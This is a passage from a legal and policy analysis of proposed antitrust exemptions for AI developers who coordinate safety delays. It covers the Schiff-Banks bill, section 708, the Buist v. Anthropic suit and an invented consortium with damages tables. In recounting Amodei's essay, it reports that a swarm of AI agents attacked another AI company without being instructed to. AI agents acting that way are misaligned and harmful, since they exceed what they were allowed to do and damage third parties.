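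Judges also rarely rule on a company's purpose before the parties have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, so the exemption would seldom end a lawsuit early. A developer could meet every other condition but fail to prove its purpose because of a disputed email. It would then face the same treble damages as a cartel member, because the bill does not limit damages to the actual loss.

### What the Attorney General could stop

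The bill allows the Attorney General to ask a court for an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law. Companies lose their immunity from an injunction if they fail to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. They also lose it if the Attorney General shows that their actions are reasonably likely to cause "an overall increase" in covered risks, even if their intentions are good.

An Attorney General might use the overall-risk test against a delay that helped foreign competitors, because the covered risks include the development of dangerous AI by the four named countries. If American developers paused for six months, the government could argue that Chinese laboratories would catch up, increasing the total danger. Developers would answer that a model with a known flaw was the greater threat. A judge would have to compare these predictions with little evidence on how much a pause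 in one country speeds up progress in another.

Harm to customers does not count under this test. If the developers proved their purpose, the Attorney General could not stop a delay on the ground that its cost was out of proportion to its benefit, even if it cost American businesses billions of dollars and reduced the risk of a cyberattack very slightly. Section 708 is better on this point because it requires the Attorney General to decide first whether a less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

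An injunction on this ground would make the developers stop, but they would not owe damages for the period before the order, because the bill removes only their immunity from injunctive relief. That seems fair to companies that acted honestly and misjudged the danger. It also means they could try a questionable delay with little legal risk, as long as their motives were honest.

### State antitrust law and the missing expiry date

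The bill borrows its definition of "antitrust laws" from CISA 2015. The definition covers the federal antitrust statutes, but it covers state antitrust laws only to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. Oddly, this means the exemption is weaker against a state's law the further that law departs from federal law.

For instance, federal law generally lets only direct buyers recover damages, while California also allows suits by people who bought through a reseller. If a court found the California rule inconsistent with federal law, those buyers might be able to sue over a delay exempt under federal law.

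The Schiff-Banks bill tries to prevent this by treating state laws as consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A state rule that allows more lawsuits need not conflict with federal law, so the exemption would probably apply to it. A state statute that expressly forbade AI developers to coordinate a pause would conflict with the bill's policy, so under the bill's wording it might fall outside the exemption. Developers would then have to argue that federal law overrides the statute. That argument is easy under CISA 2015, which expressly overrides state laws restricting the sharing it authorizes, but the Schiff-Banks bill has no such clause.

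The sponsors avoided CISA 2015's other weakness by leaving out an expiry date. With a permanent exemption, developers would not have to seek renewal every year. But Congress would never have to review whether they had abused the exemption, and few people outside the Justice Department could find out, because the notices are secret.

The AI bill would be permanent, but it takes its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from CISA 2015, which is temporary. If CISA 2015 lapsed, a plaintiff could argue that these terms no longer had a meaning. A court would more likely decide that Congress had adopted the definitions as they stood when it passed the AI law. The sponsors could avoid the question by copying the definitions into the bill.

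### Schnabel and Crane's case for the bill

Tim Schnabel, president of the Law Reform Institute, and Dan Crane argue for the bill in their Just Security article. They disclose that the institute advised the sponsors' offices on the bill and supports it. They start from the claim that fear of antitrust law deters cooperation, for which the evidence is mixed. They also argue, more originally, that some useful forms of cooperation cannot work unless several companies hold back at once.

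Their main example is distillation. A developer can slow it by first releasing a new model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with its Mythos preview. But a Chinese laboratory that cannot access one American model can copy a comparable one from another company. Limited release would therefore protect the American lead only if all developers of similar models adopted it together, and an agreement to do so could be illegal per se.

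Even a modest gain could matter because the lead is short. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found that openly downloadable models trailed closed ones on cyber skills by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Schnabel and Crane do not yet have evidence that coordinated releases would widen the gap. They refer to a forthcoming report on the question by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress.

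The other example concerns government testing. An executive order asks developers to voluntarily let the government examine new frontier models for 30 days before release. Several companies might be willing to allow 90 days, but each could fear losing customers to a rival that allowed only 30. An agreement among them to allow 90 days would solve the problem, but antitrust law is an obstacle.

The government-testing example fits the bill's wording well. The companies would delay their releases to reduce risks on the list, and they would have little commercial reason to want a longer wait. They would need to word the notice with some care, since it must name a specific risk and an examination is partly meant to find unknown ones. Naming offensive cyber weapons would probably be enough for a review of cyber capabilities.

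Distillation fits the exemption less easily. A company that stops a competitor from copying its product protects both national security and its own profits. To use the exemption, it would have to prove that protecting its profits was at most an insubstantial part of its purpose. Executives who had spent billions of dollars on a model would have trouble saying so convincingly. The bill's protection is therefore unusually uncertain for distillation, the use that Schnabel and Crane discuss at greatest length.

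They also describe the bill as following the approach of CISA 2015. That is accurate for information and assistance, but the 2015 law does not authorize competitors to withhold their products. Ten years of experience with it therefore provide little evidence of how companies would use an exemption for coordinated delay. The sponsors' press release mentions sharing threat information and coordinating "defensive measures" but not agreements to delay models, so readers could miss the difference.

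The supporters quoted in the press release also speak mainly about sharing information. Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division, calls the exemption well crafted to limit the competition risk from exchanges between rivals, but she does not address delays. Google's John Connell welcomes the chance to work on common standards and benchmarks. The bill never mentions standards, though it would probably exempt exchanges of information to build a test for a covered risk.

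Schnabel and Crane conclude that the safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". The burden of proof and the threat of treble damages would discourage a crude cartel, but most of the safeguards depend on a court examining the conduct later. The only check before a delay is a secret notice that nobody has to answer. Their confidence seems justified for information sharing, where the bill adds conditions to a model that has caused little visible trouble. Whether it is justified for coordinated delay depends heavily on how closely the Justice Department reviews the notices.

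### Three versions in five weeks

The July bill was the last of three closely related texts. Latta offered an amendment to the House defense bill on June 18. Schiff and Banks filed amendment SA 6561 to the Senate version on July 13. Its text is in the Congressional Record pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026).

| | Latta amendment | SA 6561 | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct in a delay | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate it | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate it | Coordinating it or agreeing to it |
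| Who receives the notice | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission | Attorney General | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| When self-improving AI counts | "Reasonable risk" of another listed harm | "Reasonable risk" of another listed harm | "Substantial risk" of another listed harm |
| Infrastructure risks include harm to national economic security | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extra rule on state law | No | No | Yes |

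The biggest change, shown in the top row, is that the July bill mentions agreements, which removes a doubt left by both amendments. Under either amendment, developers could safely discuss a delay, but a plaintiff could argue that agreeing to one was still illegal. The developers would reply that both amendments require notice of a "proposed coordinated delay", which would make little sense if Congress meant to protect only discussion.

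Latta's amendment also gave the government far more control. It withheld immunity whenever the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission determined that companies were not acting in good faith, or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Either agency could therefore consider competition, which the Attorney General cannot do under the July bill once the companies have proved their purpose. But developers would have been less sure of their immunity, because a new administration could make a new finding about an old agreement, and private plaintiffs would then argue that the companies had never been exempt.

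The July bill is slightly narrower on most other points. It covers self-improving AI only at a higher level of risk, and it excludes purely economic harm from attacks on infrastructure.

### In and out of the defense bill

The sponsors first tried to attach the exemption to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress passes that act every year. The House Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may debate, probably did not allow Latta's amendment, because it does not appear in its alphabetical place in *H.R. 8800*, the House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments. The House adopted an amendment renewing the Defense Production Act.

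SA 6561 was one of more than a hundred amendments that senators filed on July 13. The Senate ordered it to "lie on the table", as it normally does with amendments that have not yet come up for debate. But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations. They may have had an informal deal to include the text. It is not clear who dropped it or why, and there seems to have been no public vote on whether to include it.

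The separate bill has made little visible progress. The House sent its version, H.R. 9914, to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9914*, 2026). The Senate version, S. 5105, started with Banks as its only cosponsor (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). Neither committee appears to have voted on it.

By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Congress does not appear to have published a final compromise by early December 2026, and negotiators could still add an AI exemption. If they do not, and Congress does not pass the separate AI bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

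## The dispute over an AI exemption in autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The essay drew much more attention to the question of an antitrust exemption. Within a week, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had expressed suspicion of the idea and subscribers had sued four AI developers.

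### What the companies asked for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

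Amodei proposed three steps, none of which was to stop training models. In the first, outside evaluators would work inside each developer with the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed itself to this alone. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

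The second step raises the antitrust problem, and Amodei acknowledged that parts of it were "legally challenging". Huamani reports that Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". No official has a general power to waive section 1 of the Sherman Act, so full protection would require a section 708 agreement or a new law. A waiver for conversations wouldn't cover an agreement to act on what was discussed.

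Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei the same day. But Altman saw less need for legal protection. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates his statement to two days after the essay. The day after that statement, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

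The request later went well beyond permission to talk. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, from October, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. It is unclear which companies asked, so Altman may not have changed his mind.

### The administration's refusal

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and questioned why companies would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. His adviser David Sacks had mocked Amodei in August for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers, according to Fortune (2026).

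Trump and Sacks objected mainly to regulation. The first public sign of the administration's view on antitrust came on September 15, when Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He presented this as his personal opinion and added that Trump sets federal AI policy (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

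Some Republicans in Congress also opposed an exemption. At a Senate hearing, Josh Hawley of Missouri said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under one. The sponsors of the Schiff-Banks bill include Republicans, so the party is divided, but a bill that the president opposes is unlikely to pass.

The White House did accept voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

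The president's signature gives the companies no antitrust protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint buying program. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval gave them no immunity because Congress had not authorized it. The accord carries little antitrust risk if each company only improves its own controls and audits. If the companies later used it to agree on release dates, they would need a statutory safe harbor.

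### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the four companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly.

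The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Someone who pays $20 a month expects the model to get better over the year. If rivals agree to improve their models more slowly, that person pays the same price for a worse product. The plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. This part of their case is weak, since a careful executive would raise the legal question before making any agreement.

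The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, nor do they object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The case is still at an early stage. The court had not certified a class by October 3 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), and it does not appear to have ruled on the complaint since.

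### What the subscribers must prove

The subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement, which the Supreme Court described in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite Service* (1984) as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a court dismisses a complaint early in the case unless the facts it alleges plausibly suggest an agreement.

Public support for a slowdown may not meet this standard. An executive who says the industry should slow down may mean that Congress should require it, or that his company would slow down if others did. Neither is a promise to a competitor. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination he had in mind "will require government support", which suggests that he was not making an offer his rivals could accept immediately. The companies can also rely on *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), under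 which competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would reduce competition.

But companies can still form an illegal agreement in public. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed with a claim that four airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they offered. The passengers relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline". A year later, a judge in Atlanta ruled for Delta and AirTran in a case that relied partly on what executives had told investors about capacity and fees. In both cases the plaintiffs could also cite the airlines' actions. The AI subscribers sued six days after the essay, before any company had had much time to slow down.

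Lehane's remark is probably their best evidence because it suggests weeks of private contact. But it does not show what the companies were working on, and joint safety tests would be very different from a limit on development. In Stan's account, Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company depends more on Musk's public reply.

If the subscribers prove that the companies agreed to hold back better models, the court might apply the per se rule. Even if it applied the rule of reason instead, it would not accept safety as a defense, because of *Professional Engineers*. The subscribers would still need to show a loss to recover damages. They could seek an injunction more easily, because they would only have to show that the agreement threatened to harm them.

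Supporters of an exemption can cite the lawsuit as evidence that even talking about safety in public is risky. The Schiff-Banks bill might have protected private discussions about a covered risk, but not an agreement to slow down made without prior notice.

### Would an exemption entrench the largest developers?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) reject the companies' request outright, calling it "a ruse". They do not oppose safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until "real leadership" arrives in Washington.

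One reason for such distrust is that a slowdown tends to preserve the market as it stands. The leading developers could spend less on new models without fearing that a rival would take their customers. A smaller company usually wins customers by offering something better, so a limit on improvement hurts it most if it must join. Shared safety standards can also be expensive, and a startup has fewer sales to spread the cost over.

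In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a critic of technology companies, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei gave critics another argument by writing that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage is a sensible aim for a company worried about less careful rivals, but cartels offer their members the same benefit.

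Amodei has answered the general charge by saying that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the regulations it has supported exempt companies below a revenue threshold. A voluntary slowdown could also help smaller developers, since they could use the time to catch up if only the four largest held back.

This reply is convincing only if the smaller companies remain free to compete. If they do, the leaders would have a strong incentive to bring them into the agreement or cut off their computing power, because if smaller companies overtook them during a slowdown, the leaders would lose customers and safety would improve little. Limiting the exemption to companies' own models would close the boycott gap in the Schiff-Banks bill and also address much of this objection.

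### Safety as a cover for collusion

Makers of boiler controls and steel tubing have misused safety rules before. Such misuse would be harder to detect in the AI industry. The evidence that a model is dangerous often consists of confidential test results, and the people best able to interpret them work for the companies that would benefit from a delay. An outsider might be unable to tell whether a 60-day delay was meant to address a real danger or to reduce competition.

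This can happen even if the executives are not lying. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that moral concern and self-interest cannot be aligned in this way. He notes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. A company with mixed motives may sincerely overestimate a danger when it would profit from the remedy.

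Supporters answer that a well-drafted exemption excludes price fixing and makes companies prove their purpose. They can add that courts and juries did punish the earlier abuses. But an exemption would remove some of the liability that made those punishments possible, and a court would have to judge the companies' motives long after the delay had ended. The objection is therefore strong against coordinated delay but much weaker against sharing a warning about a flaw, which does not stop anyone from selling a product.

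Developers can already hold safety talks in a way that reduces the risk of collusion. For example, an independent chair could set the agenda, and an antitrust lawyer could attend and stop any discussion of prices or launch dates. The companies could publish minutes that omit details useful to an attacker. Each company would then decide alone what to do with its models. This arrangement would probably be enough for most exchanges of risk information, but it would not produce a binding slowdown.

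### Regulation instead of an exemption

Unlike a consortium, even an honest one, a law can bind companies that refuse to join. It also lets elected officials decide how much delay to accept for the sake of safety, and lets customers see the rule and challenge it. Private evaluators have less power than regulators. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks obey supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties.

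Supporters of an exemption can plausibly argue that a short bill already exists and would be easier to pass than a full system of regulation. Speed is a weaker and only partial argument. Congress may regulate too slowly, since Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months and the administration opposed new rules, but an exemption also needs an act of Congress unless the president uses section 708.

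They can also point out that companies influence regulation. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to prevent the release of a dangerous model. A bad law could do more lasting damage than a bad private agreement, because it would apply to everyone and might discourage Congress from passing a stronger one.

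Regulation is still the better way to impose a long or general slowdown. The case for an exemption is stronger where companies need to exchange technical warnings faster than a regulator could act on them.

### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. The question was whether antitrust law should treat such agreements as ordinary safety cooperation or give them special protection. According to the Chamber, "virtually no one" wanted Congress to write a special exemption.

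The Chamber printed seven answers, and six of them opposed an exemption. Four of those six favored guidance from the antitrust agencies or were open to it. The fifth wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. The sixth suggested that a standards organization could deal with safety under current law. The seventh expert would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, and feared a "slippery slope" without either.

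These answers are useful as arguments but are not a representative survey. The experts are anonymous, and the Chamber does not say how many it asked or how it selected the answers it printed. It also offered "an exemption or guidance" as a single option, which made support for an exemption harder to measure. The question was about slowing AI down, and the experts might have been more willing to exempt sharing safety information.

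### Would Amodei's legislation need an exemption?

In November, Amodei moved closer to the critics who want regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles. In September he had written that companies should coordinate on standards and limits, but in November he described the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

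Companies do not conspire by obeying the same law. Amodei suggests, for instance, that a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If Congress required this, four developers could all wait 90 days without needing an antitrust exemption.

Companies could still get into trouble by making private agreements alongside the law.

| Principle | Private agreement that could still break antitrust law |
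|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers agree which risks none of them will report |
| Testing and auditing | Developers choose a test that a smaller rival cannot pass |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers use the evaluators to pass release plans to one another |
| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | Developers agree to wait longer than the law requires |
| Pacing the frontier | Developers set the pace themselves, without a legal order |

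The last row matters most. If a government agency set the pace, developers would only have to comply. If Congress left the decision to an industry body, the body's members would again be competitors agreeing on output. In that case, Congress would need to say clearly that antitrust law did not apply, or at least give an agency real power to review the body's decisions.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows the risk of leaving this unclear. The exchange, which federal law required to regulate its members, ordered them to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer without giving him an explanation or a chance to respond. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's regulatory role did not protect it from antitrust liability for doing so. An AI consortium with a legal duty to set safety rules could face a similar claim if it blocked a startup's model without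 a hearing.

The November proposals would therefore remove most of the need for an exemption for coordinated delay, if the government set the rules. Developers might still want a narrower exemption for joint testing and warnings, which a speed limit would not authorize. Developers would also have no new protection until the law passed. Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily, which carries no antitrust risk as long as it acts alone. Trump's rejection of regulation in September suggests that the administration may be as unwilling to impose a slowdown as it is to let the companies agree on one.

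## One example consortium under each statute

The Model Safety Consortium and its four members are invented for this example. The members, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, are American companies that each develop frontier models and sell them by subscription. On March 1 they sign a written agreement to carry out all five activities. Their testers will share risk information and examine one another's unreleased models. A committee will write a safety standard and certify models against it. If the testers find a serious danger, the members may agree on a coordinated delay, and any three of them can vote to stop the fourth from releasing a model.

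The table below makes generous assumptions. In the SDOAA column, outsiders hold enough votes to give the committee a balance of interests. If the four developers kept all the votes, every cell in that column would be "not covered". In the section 708 column, a federal official sponsors the work and the Attorney General has approved a plan for it. The last column treats the July 2026 text of the Schiff-Banks bill as if Congress had passed it.

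| Activity | NCRPA | SDOAA | Section 708 | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing risk information | Covered: exchanging research information is a listed purpose | Partly covered: only what the standard requires, and only for the consortium itself | Covered: if the plan includes it | Covered: if it concerns one of the six listed risks |
| Joint testing | Covered: it is experimentation | Partly covered: only tests against the published standard | Covered: if the plan includes it | Covered: testing is a permitted purpose |
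| Standard and certification | Partly covered: the research and the licensing of a mark | Partly covered: protects the consortium but not the developers | Partly covered: only for defined threats to national defense | Partly covered: exchanges about tests, with no mention of certificates |
| Coordinated delay | Not covered: it restricts marketing | Not covered: it goes beyond applying a standard | Partly covered: a short delay tied to a defined threat | Covered: after a written notice, if safety is the exclusive purpose |
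| Release veto | Not covered: it restricts one member's marketing | Not covered: the consortium may refuse a certificate but not block a sale | Partly covered: an official must supervise, and the member can leave | Partly covered: each veto needs its own notice |

"Covered" means weaker protection in the first two columns than in the last two. Under the NCRPA and the SDOAA, a court can still find covered conduct illegal, while a company that meets every condition of section 708 or the bill is not liable under antitrust law.

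The release veto fits the wording of the Schiff-Banks bill, because three companies that block a fourth's model have agreed to limit the release of AI. But the Senate text requires a notice that details a specific risk, so the members could not file once for a general veto power and use it whenever they liked. They would also have more trouble proving that their purpose was safety than in a joint delay, where everyone gives up sales. If Alder, Birch and Dogwood block Cedar's model and go on selling their own, each gains customers from the veto.

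### A dangerous test result and a 90-day delay

On June 1, the joint testers find that Cedar's unreleased model can break into the control software of water treatment plants without human help. Cedar had planned to release the model on June 15. Alder and Birch have similar models almost ready, and Dogwood's is a few months behind. On June 3 the four agree to hold back all such models for 90 days, until September 1, while the water utilities repair their software.

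| Law | What the members or officials file | Who must approve | When a protected delay could start | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCRPA | Notice of the testing, to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission by May 30 | Nobody | Never | The members' names and a general description of the testing |
| SDOAA | Notice of the standards work, to the same agencies within 90 days of its start | Nobody | Never | The consortium's name and a general description of the standards work |
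| Section 708, starting from nothing | A presidential finding, a sponsor's proposal and a certification | The sponsor and the Attorney General, who consults the Federal Trade Commission | Late December, at the pace of the pandemic agreement | The Attorney General's finding, meeting notices and any records that are not secret |
| Section 708, with a plan already approved | Nothing new, if the plan allows such a delay | The sponsor, who calls and supervises the meeting | June 3 | A notice of the meeting, within ten days if it is closed |
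| Schiff-Banks bill | Written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division | Nobody | June 3, once the members have sent the notice | Nothing from the government |

The NCRPA protects the test that found the danger but not the later agreement to delay. Filing another notice to cover the delay would not help, because Congress excluded that conduct from the definition of a joint venture. The notice would also disclose the agreement to the two agencies that could sue over it.

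Under the SDOAA, the consortium can refuse Cedar a certificate immediately if the consortium's standard already covers attacks on infrastructure. It has less freedom with the other models, because the U.S. Code (2022) protects a certifier that is "using such standard" to assess conformity, which presumably means assessing a particular model. The consortium could not easily justify refusing Alder a certificate just because Cedar's model had failed, so it would have to test Alder's model first.

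During the pandemic, FEMA took 210 days to produce a plan under section 708. At that pace, if nobody has prepared an agreement in advance, a process begun on June 1 would produce a plan on December 28, almost four months after the delay was supposed to end.

A newer example was no faster, even though the president had personally ordered the program. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear fuel companies, and the department issued its own rules in August. According to the Federal Register, the head of the Antitrust Division made the required finding for three plans of action on April 17, 2026, almost eleven months after the order. The comparison is rough because some of that time went into revising the agreement.

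The nuclear notice also suggests what the public might learn about an AI plan. It lists three committees and nine subcommittees, including one on "Economics & Finance", but names no companies. It repeats the statutory finding that no less anticompetitive plan would do, but gives no reasons. Customers reading an equally brief AI notice would learn that developers might delay a model but not why 90 days was necessary. Anyone who wanted more could sue for the records in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Under the U.S. Code, that court decides for itself whether officials may withhold the records, and the officials have to justify withholding them.

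Section 708 works much better if a plan already allows delays of up to 90 days after a dangerous test. Cedar could report the result to the sponsor privately on June 1, because the rules in the eCFR exempt such one-to-one reports from the usual meeting procedures. The sponsor could then call a closed meeting for June 3.

The Schiff-Banks bill also allows the delay to begin on June 3, but members could lose their protection by acting too early. If Cedar telephones Birch on June 2 and Birch cancels its launch that afternoon, a plaintiff could argue that the coordinated delay began before the notice. The members would also be wise to send a new notice before extending the delay.

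If Dogwood never set up internal controls on how it uses what it learns from other members, it might also have no protection for joining the delay once it has received Cedar's test results. The whole exemption appears to depend on those controls.

The government would keep the notice secret, but investors might still hear about the delay. A member with publicly traded shares would normally file a quarterly report in August, and securities law might require it to disclose a delay that had seriously reduced its sales.

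### The cost of a $200 million loss

Subscribers to real AI services have already sued over an alleged slowdown, as Huamani reported in September 2026. Suppose the consortium's customers do the same. The four companies together have 20 million subscribers, who each pay $20 a month. The court finds the delay illegal and decides that it reduced the value of each subscription by a total of $10 over three months. The actual loss is therefore $200 million.

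The table assumes that judgment comes five years after the injury, that interest accrues at 4 percent a year, and that the court awards the plaintiffs $20 million in attorneys' fees. The two rows on standards use the same loss but cover a different case, in which the consortium's safety standard is illegal.

| Situation | Damages | Damages and plaintiffs' legal fees |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 3 × $200 million = $600 million | $620 million |
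| Conduct the NCRPA covers, with an effective notice | $200 million × 1.04⁵ = $243 million | $263 million |
| Conduct the NCRPA excludes, even with a notice | $600 million | $620 million |
| Illegal standard: the consortium, with an effective notice | $243 million | $263 million |
| Illegal standard: the developers on its committee | $600 million | $620 million |
| Full defense under section 708 or the Schiff-Banks bill | $0 | $0 |

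The 90-day delay belongs in the third row, so the members would owe $600 million even though they had filed a notice for their testing. The notice would help a little if the court blamed part of the loss on the testing, perhaps because the members had stopped competing on safety features. If the testing caused $20 million of the loss and the delay caused $180 million, the damages would be about $24 million plus $540 million, and the notice would have saved the members $36 million, or 6 percent. Such a small saving is probably typical, because customers lose much more when nobody can buy a model than when rivals test it.

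The plaintiffs in the illegal standard example suffered one loss, so they would not collect both $243 million and $600 million. A court would presumably count anything the consortium paid toward the larger sum. If the secretariat had only $5 million, the developers would have to pay the remaining $595 million.

Legal fees are not trebled, but they can be a burden even when a defense succeeds. The members would owe the plaintiffs nothing but would still usually have to pay their own lawyers for five years of litigation. Under the NCRPA, courts can also reduce a winner's fee award to offset costs that the winner's frivolous conduct imposed on the other side.

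A section 708 defense can also succeed in part. Suppose the approved plan allows a delay of 60 days, but the members hold back their models for 90. If customers' losses build up evenly, the last 30 days account for a third of the $200 million, or about $67 million. After trebling, the members would owe $200 million for those 30 days, as much as the actual loss from the whole delay.

Partial success is less likely under the Schiff-Banks bill, because a substantial commercial purpose could make the members lose the whole exemption and owe $600 million.

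### Strength, speed and supervision

In the NCRPA and section 708, Congress gave more protection to companies that accept more supervision. A research venture that files a notice under the NCRPA is liable only for single damages, while companies under section 708 can escape liability completely but must work under officials' direction.

The SDOAA doesn't fit this pattern well. It requires more of the consortium than the NCRPA does, yet leaves the developers exposed to treble damages. It relies mainly on other participants for supervision, since they can object to a draft and appeal. They are likely to notice a standard that disadvantages them, but have less reason to notice harm to customers who don't take part in the process.

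The Schiff-Banks bill would depart from the pattern by completely exempting a delay in return for one secret notice. On June 3 the consortium's members could start the delay immediately, but they might have to wait years for a court to decide whether their purpose qualified for the exemption. Under section 708 they would be mostly sure of their protection before they began, although a court could still find that the official had not actively supervised them.

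Customers would also lose the chance they have under section 708 to read a finding and object, so they would depend on the Antitrust Division to investigate before September 1.

None of the laws compared here combines complete protection, an immediate start and close public supervision without advance preparation. Section 708 comes closest if a plan is already in place, because officials have done the time-consuming work before the emergency.

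### Would a combination work?

The consortium could try to use each existing law for the activity it suits best. It would file an NCRPA notice for joint testing, let a separate standards organization handle certification, and ask the government to sponsor a section 708 agreement to cover release delays. It would give up the release veto, but the standards organization could refuse a certificate and the federal sponsor could ask a developer to wait.

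In the June emergency, the testers would report their result under the research venture. Cedar would take it to the sponsor, who would call the meeting about a delay. The standards organization would decide separately whether to certify Cedar's model. If all three arrangements were in place, the members would face at most single damages for the testing and could have a full defense for the delay.

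The three bodies would have to be separate in practice. The same engineers might easily run the tests, vote on the standard and attend the section 708 meetings, and a plaintiff would then describe the bodies as one cartel. The consortium could reduce this risk by giving the standards organization its own board and staff, with a majority from outside the four developers. It would also need to keep any discussion of release dates out of the testing venture and within the supervised meetings.

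Sharing information between the bodies creates another difficulty. The NCRPA notice is mostly confidential, but members of a section 708 agreement must keep their related messages for five years and let officials copy them. That rule probably covers Cedar's test report once the report becomes the basis for a delay. The sponsor could withhold trade secrets from the public, but the testers should expect antitrust officials to read what they write.

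The standards part is the least suited to an emergency, because a balanced organization cannot quickly add a newly discovered danger to its standard. The expert who suggested a standards organization to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce may be right that such a body could decide what a safe model should do, but it could not make three competitors wait while a fourth repairs its model.

Finding a sponsor is the greatest obstacle. The Trump administration has used section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions, so it has no general objection to the law. But both programs are meant to strengthen supply, and Law360 reports that the administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging". Even a willing official at the Department of Energy could not reuse the nuclear rules as written, because the eCFR version applies only to agreements with domestic nuclear energy companies and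 still describes their purpose as expanding supply.

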